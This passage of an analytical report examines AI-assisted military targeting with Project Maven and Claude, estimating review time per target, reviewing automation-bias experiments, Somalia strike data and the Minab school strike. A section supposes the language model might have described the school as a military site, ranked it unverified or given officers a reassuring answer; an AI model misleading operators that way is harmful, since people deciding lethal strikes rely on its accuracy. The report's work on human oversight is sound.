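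*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which participants received a general warning in advance about AI as a source of information. The warning reduced their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements on their reasoning. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's "machine-generated" label could have the same weakness. An officer might read the label, agree that machines make mistakes, and still believe the sentence about the launcher.

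### Remedies and the time they take

Several remedies could raise the catch rate, but most have not yet been tested with targeting staff. The table uses invented times to estimate the extra work for 1,000 recommendations, assuming each ordinary review takes three minutes, or 50 hours in total.

| Remedy | Assumption | Extra time per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | 30 seconds for the first judgement | 8.3 hours |
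| Forced delay | 20 seconds before the approve button works | 5.6 hours |
| Displayed uncertainty | 5 seconds to read it | 1.4 hours |
| Second independent reviewer | Reviews the 900 recommendations that the first reviewer approved | 45 hours |
| Planted errors | 100 false recommendations added to the queue | 5 hours |

**Deciding first.** "Cognitive forcing" is researchers' term for measures that make people think before accepting advice. An earlier paper listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports in its title that such measures can reduce overreliance. Both aircraft experiments required an answer before the advice appeared, but neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they did not test whether answering first helps. Even after answering first, civilians changed to a wrong answer in about 18 per cent of trials with wrong AI advice. The method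 is also awkward to use with Maven's map, because a yellow box around a lorry already shows what the software detected. The reviewer would have to see the image without the box or label, name the objects in it, and only then see what the software had marked.

A forced delay gives a reviewer time to check a recommendation but no reason to do so. Someone with a long queue may spend a 20-second delay reading the next recommendation. The delay would probably be more useful if the screen showed the original image and the record's date during it. Staff could reserve the delay for targets that are not urgent.

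People differ in how much they respond to information about a source's reliability. West Point cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. For the matched civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues randomly assigned right and wrong advice to both kinds of source, so the one described as better tested was no more reliable, and the cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. Displaying a confidence score would have the same problem if the detector was poorly calibrated, like the overconfident Air Force system described earlier.

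**A second reviewer.** If two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, only 2 of the 50 wrong recommendations pass both of them. Two who each catch 30 per cent let through about 25, compared with 10 for a single careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent. Adding a reviewer also blocks more correct recommendations. If each careful reviewer rejects about 6 per cent of them, the number rejected rises from 60 to about 116.

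Two reviewers can't easily make independent judgments when they use the same screen. If a target record is false and nothing else on the screen contradicts it, both will probably miss the error. The second reviewer may also defer to the first one's approval if it is visible. For the second review to add much, the reviewer should work without seeing the first decision and, ideally, use a different source, such as a new photograph or a report from someone who knows the town.

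A supervisor can plant recommendations known to be false among the real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects. This measures the catch rate directly, whereas errors in real recommendations may be discovered only after a strike, if at all. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent. Catching 30 of 100 narrows the range to about 21 to 40 per cent. The planted errors must also resemble the dangerous real ones. An eight-year-old record for a building that has since become a clinic would test whether the reviewer had checked the date. Catching an obvious error, such as a swimming pool labelled as a tank, would show only that the reviewer was paying attention.

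The software would have to stop every planted recommendation from becoming a strike order, even if the reviewer approved it. A force might therefore first run the test on a separate training copy of the system, using real target folders from past operations and the staff who normally review such folders. Recording the time spent on each folder would then show how the catch rate changes when staff have one minute to decide instead of ten.

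## What exercises and wartime figures show about review time

No public figure shows how long US staff spend checking a target before a strike. Officials and journalists have published the size of a targeting team, the number of decisions the Army hopes to make in an hour, and the number of targets US forces hit. These numbers allow a rough estimate of the labour available for each target, but not of how much of it staff spent on checking.

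### What each figure measures

| Figure | Origin | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matching more than 2,000 | Army exercises of 2023–2024, compared with a unit from 2003 | Staff |
| 1,000 in one hour | An Army aim, described by an intelligence official in May 2025 | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | US Central Command, for the first day of the Iran war in February 2026 | Targets hit |
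| More than 13,000 in 38 days | The White House, April 2026 | Targets hit |
| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 | Katrina Manson's reporting, 2026 | Targets "processed" in one account, "identified and hit" in another |

The staffing figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the corps used Maven to match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled targets that had to be attacked quickly. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. It is unclear from this wording whether all 2,000 worked in the older cell or some supported it from elsewhere. The count of 20 also excludes people who helped the newer cell, such as those who labelled images to train its detectors.

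The assessment, as quoted, doesn't define performance, which could mean targets per day or the time from detection to attack. Whitworth, then NGA's director, made a similar claim in a speech covered in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). He added that in another exercise Maven had cut the time between sensing and attacking a target from hours to minutes. Neither account includes the number of wrong targets. Exercise organisers could probably supply it, because they usually know what each target is.

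Whitworth also described the Army's aim of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions in an hour. Dismissals count towards the total, so a unit that examined 1,000 detections in an hour would meet the aim whether it rejected 900 of them or accepted them all. The number of rejections would therefore be more informative than the total.

CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which it says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. But Manson told Hendrix that the number was not necessarily due to AI. More aircraft and missiles, or a longer list of targets prepared in advance, could also have raised it.

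The pace of strikes soon fell. Bateman and Manson (2026), in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, put the total at about 6,000 targets after ten days. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces therefore hit roughly 560 targets a day from the second day to the tenth, and about 250 a day after that.

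### The claim of 5,000 targets

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), based on an interview with Manson, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, attributes the higher figure to an NGA official.

Accounts differ on whether the 5,000 is per day or per hour. Both accounts cited here give it per day, which fits the official's claim that language models made targeting five times as fast, since the earlier figure was 1,000 a day. A rate of 5,000 an hour would be a 120-fold increase.

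According to the review, the United States can "identify and hit" 5,000 targets each day. At that rate, US forces would have hit 190,000 targets in 38 days, about 14 times the number the White House reported. The 5,000 is therefore a claimed capacity, probably for sorting or preparing candidate targets. Weapons, aircraft and the supply of worthwhile targets would limit the number of strikes well before the software did.

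Some of the 5,000 may not be targets in the legal sense. Central Command's spokesperson told Manson that AI tools help to generate "points of interest". According to Manson, US staff helping Ukraine in 2022 used a similarly vague term for the locations they passed on, to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Ukrainian forces sometimes acted on these locations within seconds of the Americans finding them. If Maven's 5,000 are points of this kind, most of the validation remains to be done after the software has finished.

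### Minutes of labour per target

If 20 people are on duty at every hour of the day, as many as in the Scarlet Dragon cell, they provide 28,800 minutes of labour a day (20 × 24 × 60). The last column of the table assumes that a quarter of this time, an invented share, goes to verification and the rest to finding targets, choosing weapons, talking to units and assessing damage.

| Targets per day | Total labour per target | Labour for verification |
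|---|---|---|
| 342 (average number hit over 38 days) | 84 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5,000 | Under 6 minutes | Under 90 seconds |

The Army's aim would leave even less time. In one hour, 20 people have 1,200 minutes between them, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 decisions. Reviewing each decision for three minutes would take 50 people doing nothing else in that hour.

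The number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran war is unknown. If it was 200, every time in the table would be ten times as long. The time in the first row is also too high, because staff had to review the candidates they rejected as well as the targets that US forces hit. If they considered three candidates for every target hit, the 84 minutes would fall to 28.

An average review time can also result from staff spending less time on clear targets and more on doubtful ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 targets are radar stations and missile sites that the 20 people can confirm with five minutes of labour each, leaving about four hours of labour for each of the other 100. This works only if staff can tell which targets are doubtful. If the database still lists a school as part of a military base, as reportedly happened at Minab, staff could put the school in the five-minute group.

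A force that hits 1,000 targets in a day may have reviewed some of them earlier. US planners had probably prepared many of the Iranian targets years ahead, since factories, headquarters and many air defence sites stay in one place. Klare reports a partial White House breakdown by type, with more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The breakdown does not separate targets prepared before the war from those that staff found during it.

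The two groups carry different risks. With a prepared target, the main danger is that the site has changed since someone last checked it. If 20 people had spent the week before the war rechecking a list of 1,000, they would have had more than three hours of labour for each target, so a shortage of time would be a poor excuse for missing an outdated record. Nobody has a week to check a missile launcher that appears on the road during the war. Manson expected many of the targets to be moving, and Klare writes that Maven can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Haste is a greater danger for targets on these later lists, even though US forces hit fewer targets per day as the war went on.

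### Whether faster work leaves more time for checking

The best argument that speed helps review comes from Drew Cukor's estimate that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is right, software could save a lot of time without removing any checks.

Even a large increase in the number of targets handled is compatible with better review. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes of labour, 97 to gather information and 3 to analyse it. If software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes, the same staff can handle ten times as many targets with 3 minutes of analysis each, or five times as many with 13 minutes each.

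The larger claims, however, would mean that people spend less time analysing each target than before, even if gathering took no time. The NGA official in Manson's book attributed a tenfold gain in speed to computer vision and a further fivefold gain to language models, or fiftyfold in total. If that means the same staff handle fifty times as many targets, each target gets 2 minutes of labour, less than the 3 minutes that analysis alone used to take. The Scarlet Dragon comparison, with the same performance from one hundredth of the staff, leaves 1 minute per target.

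Cukor's percentages were a rough recollection, and he was not describing the 2003 cell, so the result is only a rough guide. Some of the official's fiftyfold gain may also come from shorter waits, which don't reduce the work people do. Software can also take over some analysis without any loss. CSIS gives the example of counting the vehicles or people in an image, a task a person gains little from repeating for every picture.

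CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because users can assign tasks and confirm the software's labels in the same interface. Analysts also no longer have to move data between separate systems by hand, so they may make fewer mistakes copying coordinates. A faster process could also use fresher information, since a lorry is more likely to be where the picture shows it after ten minutes than after six hours.

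These points show that rigour is possible at higher speed, but CSIS presents no error rates or review times to show that staff achieve it. Official statements are no more specific. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster. His command has also said that AI shortened some processes from days or hours to seconds. This replaces a human check if the software is comparing reports about a site for contradictions, but not if it is only fetching them.

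Manson interviewed an Army artillery targeter who had been sceptical of the software but came to trust it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Manson told GZERO Media that the process is now so fast that people are losing the ability to check its output.

This is one man's experience, and repeated acceptance is not always a mistake. If 98 of 100 suggestions are right, a careful reviewer will accept nearly all of them too. GZERO Media does not report how many of the suggestions he received were wrong, or whether each click approved a strike or only added a candidate to a list for others to examine. If it only added a candidate, the harm depends on what those others do. They may take his click as proof that a person has checked the target, and not check it themselves.

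He could see little of the reasoning behind each suggestion, so extra time alone would not have helped him. This is a stronger challenge to CSIS's conclusion. Reviewers need both time and evidence, and throughput figures don't measure either. His shift from scepticism to routine acceptance also fits the earlier finding that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate.

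Klare reports that Nilza Amaral, who heads research on global governance and security at the London think tank Chatham House, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Maven's logs could show whether this has happened if they record review times and rejections.

### Reported review times for Israel's Lavender system

Journalists have reported much shorter reviews in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham wrote in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* about Lavender, a system that rated Palestinians in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him they had often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

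The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts of their practice early in the war do not rule out such directives, since officers may not always have followed them. But the military's denial that it used such a system directly contradicts Abraham's report, and outsiders cannot settle that dispute without the military's records.

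The 20 seconds the officers described and the roughly six minutes per target calculated above measure different things. The officers were describing one person's final check, whereas the six minutes is all the labour a hypothetical team could give to each target. The last person on that team to approve a target might still look at it for only 20 seconds.

Another difference is that Maven's detectors mark objects, while Lavender reportedly rated people. A reviewer can compare an object's label with the picture, but no picture can show whether a man belongs to an armed group. Confirming that a target is male would catch only the errors in which Lavender had listed a woman. Similarly, a quick look at a building in Maven can confirm that it is a building, but not that it is a military target.

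Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser who interviewed Manson, said that AI had let Israel attack targets in Gaza at a speed and scale "probably beyond what can be responsibly processed by its military". This was his opinion, and he gave no figures for review time. Manson has not reported a 20-second check in US operations, so the Gaza accounts show what can happen under pressure but are not evidence of American practice.

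### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

If faster targeting leaves less time for checking, civilian deaths might rise after a force adopts it. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, looked for such a rise in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson, reports that US special forces there received Project Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. The first three rows of the table give figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news summary of the study, and the last row is derived from them.

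| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Airwars counted at least 79, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

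Only the increase per strike could indicate that targeting became less careful, and the evidence for that increase is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, chance alone could produce the difference between the two shares. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one strike on a crowded place can add many deaths.

Washington also changed its strike policy in 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, likewise describes a lower threshold for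 drone strikes and the transfer of approval away from the White House. Bot Mutiny reports that private contractors also took on a larger role.

Each of these changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths without any new software. The policy could also have increased Maven's effect, since software that finds more targets matters more when more officers are allowed to approve strikes on less certain evidence. Comparing the two periods cannot separate these explanations. Airwars and its publishing partner, *The Intercept*, acknowledge that other factors contributed and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

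Later figures suggest that policy strongly influences the number of strikes. Oladipo, citing the think tank New America, reports 144 US strikes in Somalia in the first year of Trump's second term, more than half the total for his first term. Maven arrived in Somalia seven years before that increase began.

The technology in the study was also an early version, without language models. Manson's book reports that the first detectors were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny notes that *The Intercept* does not apply those figures to Somalia, the source of the video that first trained the algorithms. The risk there may have come as much from the people in charge as from the software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration with military units, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known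 wars.

A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same country and under the same rules. Researchers would need to know which strikes used the software and how long staff reviewed each target, and they would need reliable casualty counts. Official counts have become harder to get because US Africa Command has stopped giving reporters casualty estimates while it finalises a policy, though it says the pause is temporary.

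## What investigations of mistaken strikes found

US forces probably struck the school in Minab because an intelligence database still listed its building as a military site, about ten years after a wall had separated it from the neighbouring base. Satellite images and officials' accounts to several news organisations support this explanation. Some officials also say that staff relied too heavily on Maven to notice outdated intelligence, but the evidence for this is weaker.

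The Pentagon began its inquiry into the Iran school strike in March 2026 and has not published it. In mid-October officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most public information about the findings therefore comes from unnamed people. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* both summarise Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which cited more than two dozen current and former officials. These officials may know the findings well, but they may also have reasons to blame another office or the software.

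### How a base building became a school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army. The table combines several analyses of satellite images. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) contains the newspaper's own analysis. The account of CNN's analysis comes from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* and from 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

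| Date | What the images show | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound | CNN |
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall separates them, and the school has its own entrances | The Washington Post |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Bloomberg |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it | The Washington Post |
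| December 2025 | Many people appear to be playing in the school yard | CNN |

This is the strongest evidence in the case, because other analysts can check it against commercial images. It also makes it harder to attribute the error to old images alone. The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery, and *The Free Press Journal* adds that it did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the wall, and images from 2018 already showed a football pitch. CNN's sources said that some of the target intelligence was at least ten years old, so it could predate the wall. Either staff used older images than the *Times* reported, or they had images that showed the changes and did not recognise them. Newer images would solve only the first problem.

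In 2019 an intelligence analyst studying possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries an earlier Bloomberg report. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the remarks never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

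Accounts differ on how explicit the analyst was. The Los Angeles Times describes remarks about changes at the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A later reader could more easily overlook a remark about a change, such as a new wall, than a statement that the building was now a school.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. Its partly automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. Intelligence staff already knew that updating old data takes a long time. In the mid-2010s, some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and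 an effort begun in 2017 to update several thousand North Korean targets took more than a year.

### The weeks before the strike

Planners had to update many Iranian records quickly. Three people told CNN that Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts first updated records for the highest-priority targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most immediate threat to US forces. They had not updated the records for many fixed, lower-priority sites when the war began.

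Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that staff had to update the Iranian records before using them. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which also relays CNN's report. Two of the unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied these allegations.

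It is less clear what the planners thought the building was. One person told *The Washington Post* that planners had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but could not tell whether the missile had hit the wrong building or planners had mistaken the school for the depot. *The New York Times*, as cited by Human Rights Watch, reported that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. If that is right, the missile went where the officers intended, but their description of the building was wrong.

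Maven was in use throughout this planning. The *Washington Post* reports that the system suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance, but does not report that it did any of this for the school. A former senior defence official said that the United States had prepared targets in Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the *Post* could not establish whether the school was one of them.

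It is also unclear who checked the entry. Central Command vetted targets before the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times, but three people familiar with vetting told the *Post* that older targets may not have been vetted again. *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, a report by the Iranian Mehr News Agency, relays a claim from Bloomberg's sources that no member of the command's civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Mehr has an obvious interest in American guilt. The team's reduction from ten people to one is better supported, since both CNN and the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported it.

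### The missiles and the death toll

On the morning of 28 February, school staff heard that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 and phoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike hit the school at around 10:45, but a father whose two sons died in it told The Washington Post that he had reached the front door at about 11:20 and was waiting for them when the first missile hit.

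Bloomberg's sources said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Just Security, a US legal and policy site, counts three impacts on the compound. It says the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room after the first impact, and the second hit that room. AP found damage to at least five buildings across the compound but could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself.

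The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The *Post* had eight munitions experts review a video that appeared to show a Tomahawk striking a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has that missile. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that, within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment also indicated that the United States was responsible. The administration has not accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that he did not think it was "us", and in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

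Published death tolls range from 156 to more than 180. The prosecutor's figures in the table come from DeCamp (2026), *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 identified, up to 168 in all | 123 of those identified |
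| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by AP | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by the *Post* in March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |

The Airwars count is the most reliable because its researchers spent months matching names and identities. The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so the figure of 182 may come from adding 14 teachers to a total that already included them. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead, and AP describes boys and girls using separate rooms in the same building, although many reports call the site a girls' school.

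### Reliance on Maven or an old record

Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much, expecting it to detect old intelligence or contradictions between sources in the material on possible targets. The Free Press Journal reports that the system combines more than 150 data inputs. A user could reasonably assume that it had compared them, and could take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Relying on the absence of a warning in this way would be an error of omission, the second form of automation bias described earlier.

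Maven could also have contributed to the mistake without anyone trusting it too much. If CSIS is right that Maven increased the number of first-day targets tenfold, US forces could have hit only about 100 without it, and a low-priority building in Minab might not have been among them. Analysts would then have had more time to update the building's record.

In a *Guardian* essay that began as *Kill Chain* in his newsletter, Artificial Bureaucracy, Kevin T. Baker argues that focusing on whether Claude selected the school hides a larger problem. According to the Longreads summary (2026), that problem is the military's effort to compress the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. People chose to remove humans from the process, which left ample room for error.

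Baker draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* examines how formal procedures hide the work behind their results. A plan looks complete afterwards because it leaves that work out. The target folder for the school described the building as a military facility and omitted the analyst's remarks, so an officer could have read every page without finding a reason to question that description. The same omission could have happened with paper files.

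Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reaches a similar conclusion, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame analysts for missing publicly available information about the school and changes in satellite images. It adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, but nobody has tested that claim. Software might have marked the football pitch, but someone would have had to run it on recent images of the site and attach the result to the target record.

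The evidence better supports Baker's explanation of where the error began. The record was wrong for years before the war, and several reviews failed to correct it when nobody was rushing to fill a strike list. The false entry would have been in the database even without Maven.

It is harder to judge whether reliance on Maven then stopped people from catching the error. Bloomberg's sources referred to "some" personnel, and the published summaries do not connect them to this target. Their account also partly conflicts with CNN's report, because if commanders saw and overrode warnings that the records were old, they knew about the problem without needing Maven. Both reports could be true if the commanders knew about the warnings but the staff who prepared targets in Maven did not.

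It therefore matters especially whether Maven displayed those warnings. If a warning stored in MIDB was lost when Maven imported the record, Maven's users would have missed the one sign that something was wrong, which staff using the old database directly could have seen. If the warning did appear in Maven, the fault would lie mainly with the people who ignored it. None of the published accounts describes what Maven's users saw.

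### Palantir's reply and its later tools

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was responsible for the strike. People familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the information it supplies, but said that users can come to expect more from an AI system than the contract promises.

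Palantir's reply is consistent with the public evidence. Zee News reports no sign that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. But even if Palantir is right about its contract and the software worked as specified, it could have misled officers about what it checks, so that they believed it would warn them. Palantir's training material and the on-screen wording would help show whether that belief was reasonable.

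Palantir later developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag information that could disqualify it, according to Zee News. The tools suggest that such a check was technically possible. They do not establish that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier, and companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause.

No public test shows how often the new tools catch a stale record. They would have helped at Minab only if they had searched a source with the correct information, such as the 2019 remarks or a public map, and had given a more specific warning than the ones in MIDB. Suppose 600 of 1,000 records on a strike list are out of date, and five of those describe buildings that have become schools or clinics. A warning on all 600 would give a hurried commander very little help in finding those five. A message such as "public map shows a school at these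 coordinates" would be much harder to ignore.

### Which checks could have stopped the strike

A recent image would probably have been enough if someone had used it to check what the building was. CNN's image from December 2025 was between 59 and 89 days old on the day of the strike, within the US military's 90-day limit for such imagery. The published accounts do not show whether targeting staff had this image. An analyst who opened it only to confirm the outline of a "factory" might also have missed the children, as earlier reviewers apparently missed the football pitch.

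Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have made the 2019 remarks available, but someone would still have had to read them. The connection would have worked best if a remark such as "appears to be a school" had automatically suspended the target until a second person resolved the question. Only storing the remark with the record would have been less reliable, especially if other staff had later reviewed the building and left its label unchanged.

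Simple software could have stopped the strike if the school had been on the no-strike list. MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a program could compare them and block any place that appears on both. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told AP that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. Cuts to the office then stopped its work on updating the list.

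Automated searches of public maps could find many missing schools. Some targeting experts favour this approach, and the Pentagon announced a similar AI project in June 2026. The play area in Minab had been visible on Google Earth for about nine years. Such searches would miss unmarked schools and could produce false alarms where a map is old or a military academy is called a school. A person would have to check each match, which is much less work than checking every target.

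More time alone would not have guaranteed a correction, since nobody updated the record in the seven years after the analyst's note. In the final weeks, however, analysts ran out of time before they reached sites like this one. The North Korean effort took more than a year, so a few extra days might not have helped much either. It would have been quicker for commanders to leave unverified fixed sites off the first day's list. Since a building does not move, they could have struck it a week later if it proved to be a military target. They would have lost some surprise, because the enemy could have moved people or equipment out in the meantime.

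A civilian-harm reviewer might have noticed the school by looking beyond the target record. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the US previously used several intelligence sources, teams to advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation before approval that the target was a lawful military objective. But one reviewer could not have covered the opening strikes, because reviewing 1,000 targets at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. A team of ten would need almost 17 hours each, which is possible over a few days. Whether anyone looked at this site could therefore have depended on the team's size, although ten people who relied on the same database entry could all have missed the school.

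The strike's timing did not cause the mistake, but it affected how many people died. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the strike came on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian school week. A night strike on the same coordinates would have destroyed an almost empty building. Even planners who thought the site was a factory could have struck at night to spare its workers.

### The language model's part

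Claude was available in the version of Maven that US forces used during the opening strikes. Two people familiar with its use told The Washington Post that combining Maven and Claude was speeding up the campaign and turning battle planning that had taken weeks into real-time work. Their account concerns the campaign as a whole.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The *Post* attributed target suggestions to Maven, which contains detectors and a ranking algorithm as well as Claude. The Decoder's number is close to Central Command's count of targets hit in the first 24 hours. The site may therefore have credited Claude with the work of several programs and counted targets that US forces struck as targets that Claude suggested.

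No public evidence shows whether a language model read, summarised or recommended the school's record. Lawfare, a national security law site, notes that suspicion fell on Claude partly because the strike came days after Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon, but that timing is not evidence about how the target was chosen. As with Claude's wider role, Maven's logs could settle the question if they record which prompts retrieved the building's entry.

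The model could have contributed to the strike in several ways. It might have described the building as an IRGC facility without mentioning the record's age. It might have ranked the building above sites that analysts had verified. Or an officer might have asked it whether any source contradicted the target list and received a reassuring answer because the model had no access to the tool that held the 2019 remarks. Each would require a different fix. If the model never processed the record, replacing Claude with another company's model would not prevent a similar strike.

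### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, a US attack near the Syrian village of Barisha killed two men in a van and maimed a third. A detection by Maven, which had no language model at the time, reportedly preceded the attack.

The Minab record described a fixed building, and a recent picture could have shown that the record was wrong. A detection of a moving van, as at Barisha, is already current, and another picture a minute later would show the same van. The crew at Barisha needed to know who was inside and what the occupants intended to do, which computer vision cannot establish from above. They also had far less time than planners who choose buildings weeks ahead.

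The order of events does not prove that the detection caused the attack, because the crew might have seen the van themselves and fired without help from the software. To establish Maven's role, investigators would need to know when the detection appeared, who saw it, and whether that person's words or actions changed what the crew believed. A detection that first drew attention to the van would be an important cause, even if the crew made every later decision themselves.

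### From single cases to an error rate

The Minab strike became widely known because more than 100 children died there. If US forces had used an equally old record to strike an empty warehouse, the public might never have learned of the mistake. The number of known mistakes is therefore a minimum. CNN's sources say that many lower-priority records were still out of date when the war began, but nobody has published how many of those sites US forces struck or how many of the records were wrong.

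The Pentagon could estimate how often strikes relied on false records by comparing the records for a random sample of the more than 13,000 targets that US forces hit with images from shortly before each strike. If a sample of 300 contained six false records, the estimated error rate would be 2 per cent, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4 per cent. Across 13,000 targets, that would mean roughly 120 to 560 strikes based on false records. To find out whether Maven raised or lowered the rate, investigators would need to make the same comparison for strikes that staff planned without it.

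## Who is legally and morally answerable when a recommendation is wrong

If a mistaken strike breaks the rules of targeting, international law holds the attacking state responsible, whatever software its forces used. Victims may still find no court that will hear their claim. Prosecuting a person is harder, because most of the relevant crimes depend on what that person knew. When an interface combines detections with language-model reports, one person may know the detector's score and another may know the age of the record, but possibly nobody knows how the language model reworded either. US law also gives the software's suppliers strong defences against victims' claims.

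### The rules for choosing targets

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but both must still follow customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. Customary law includes the treaty's main rules on targeting.

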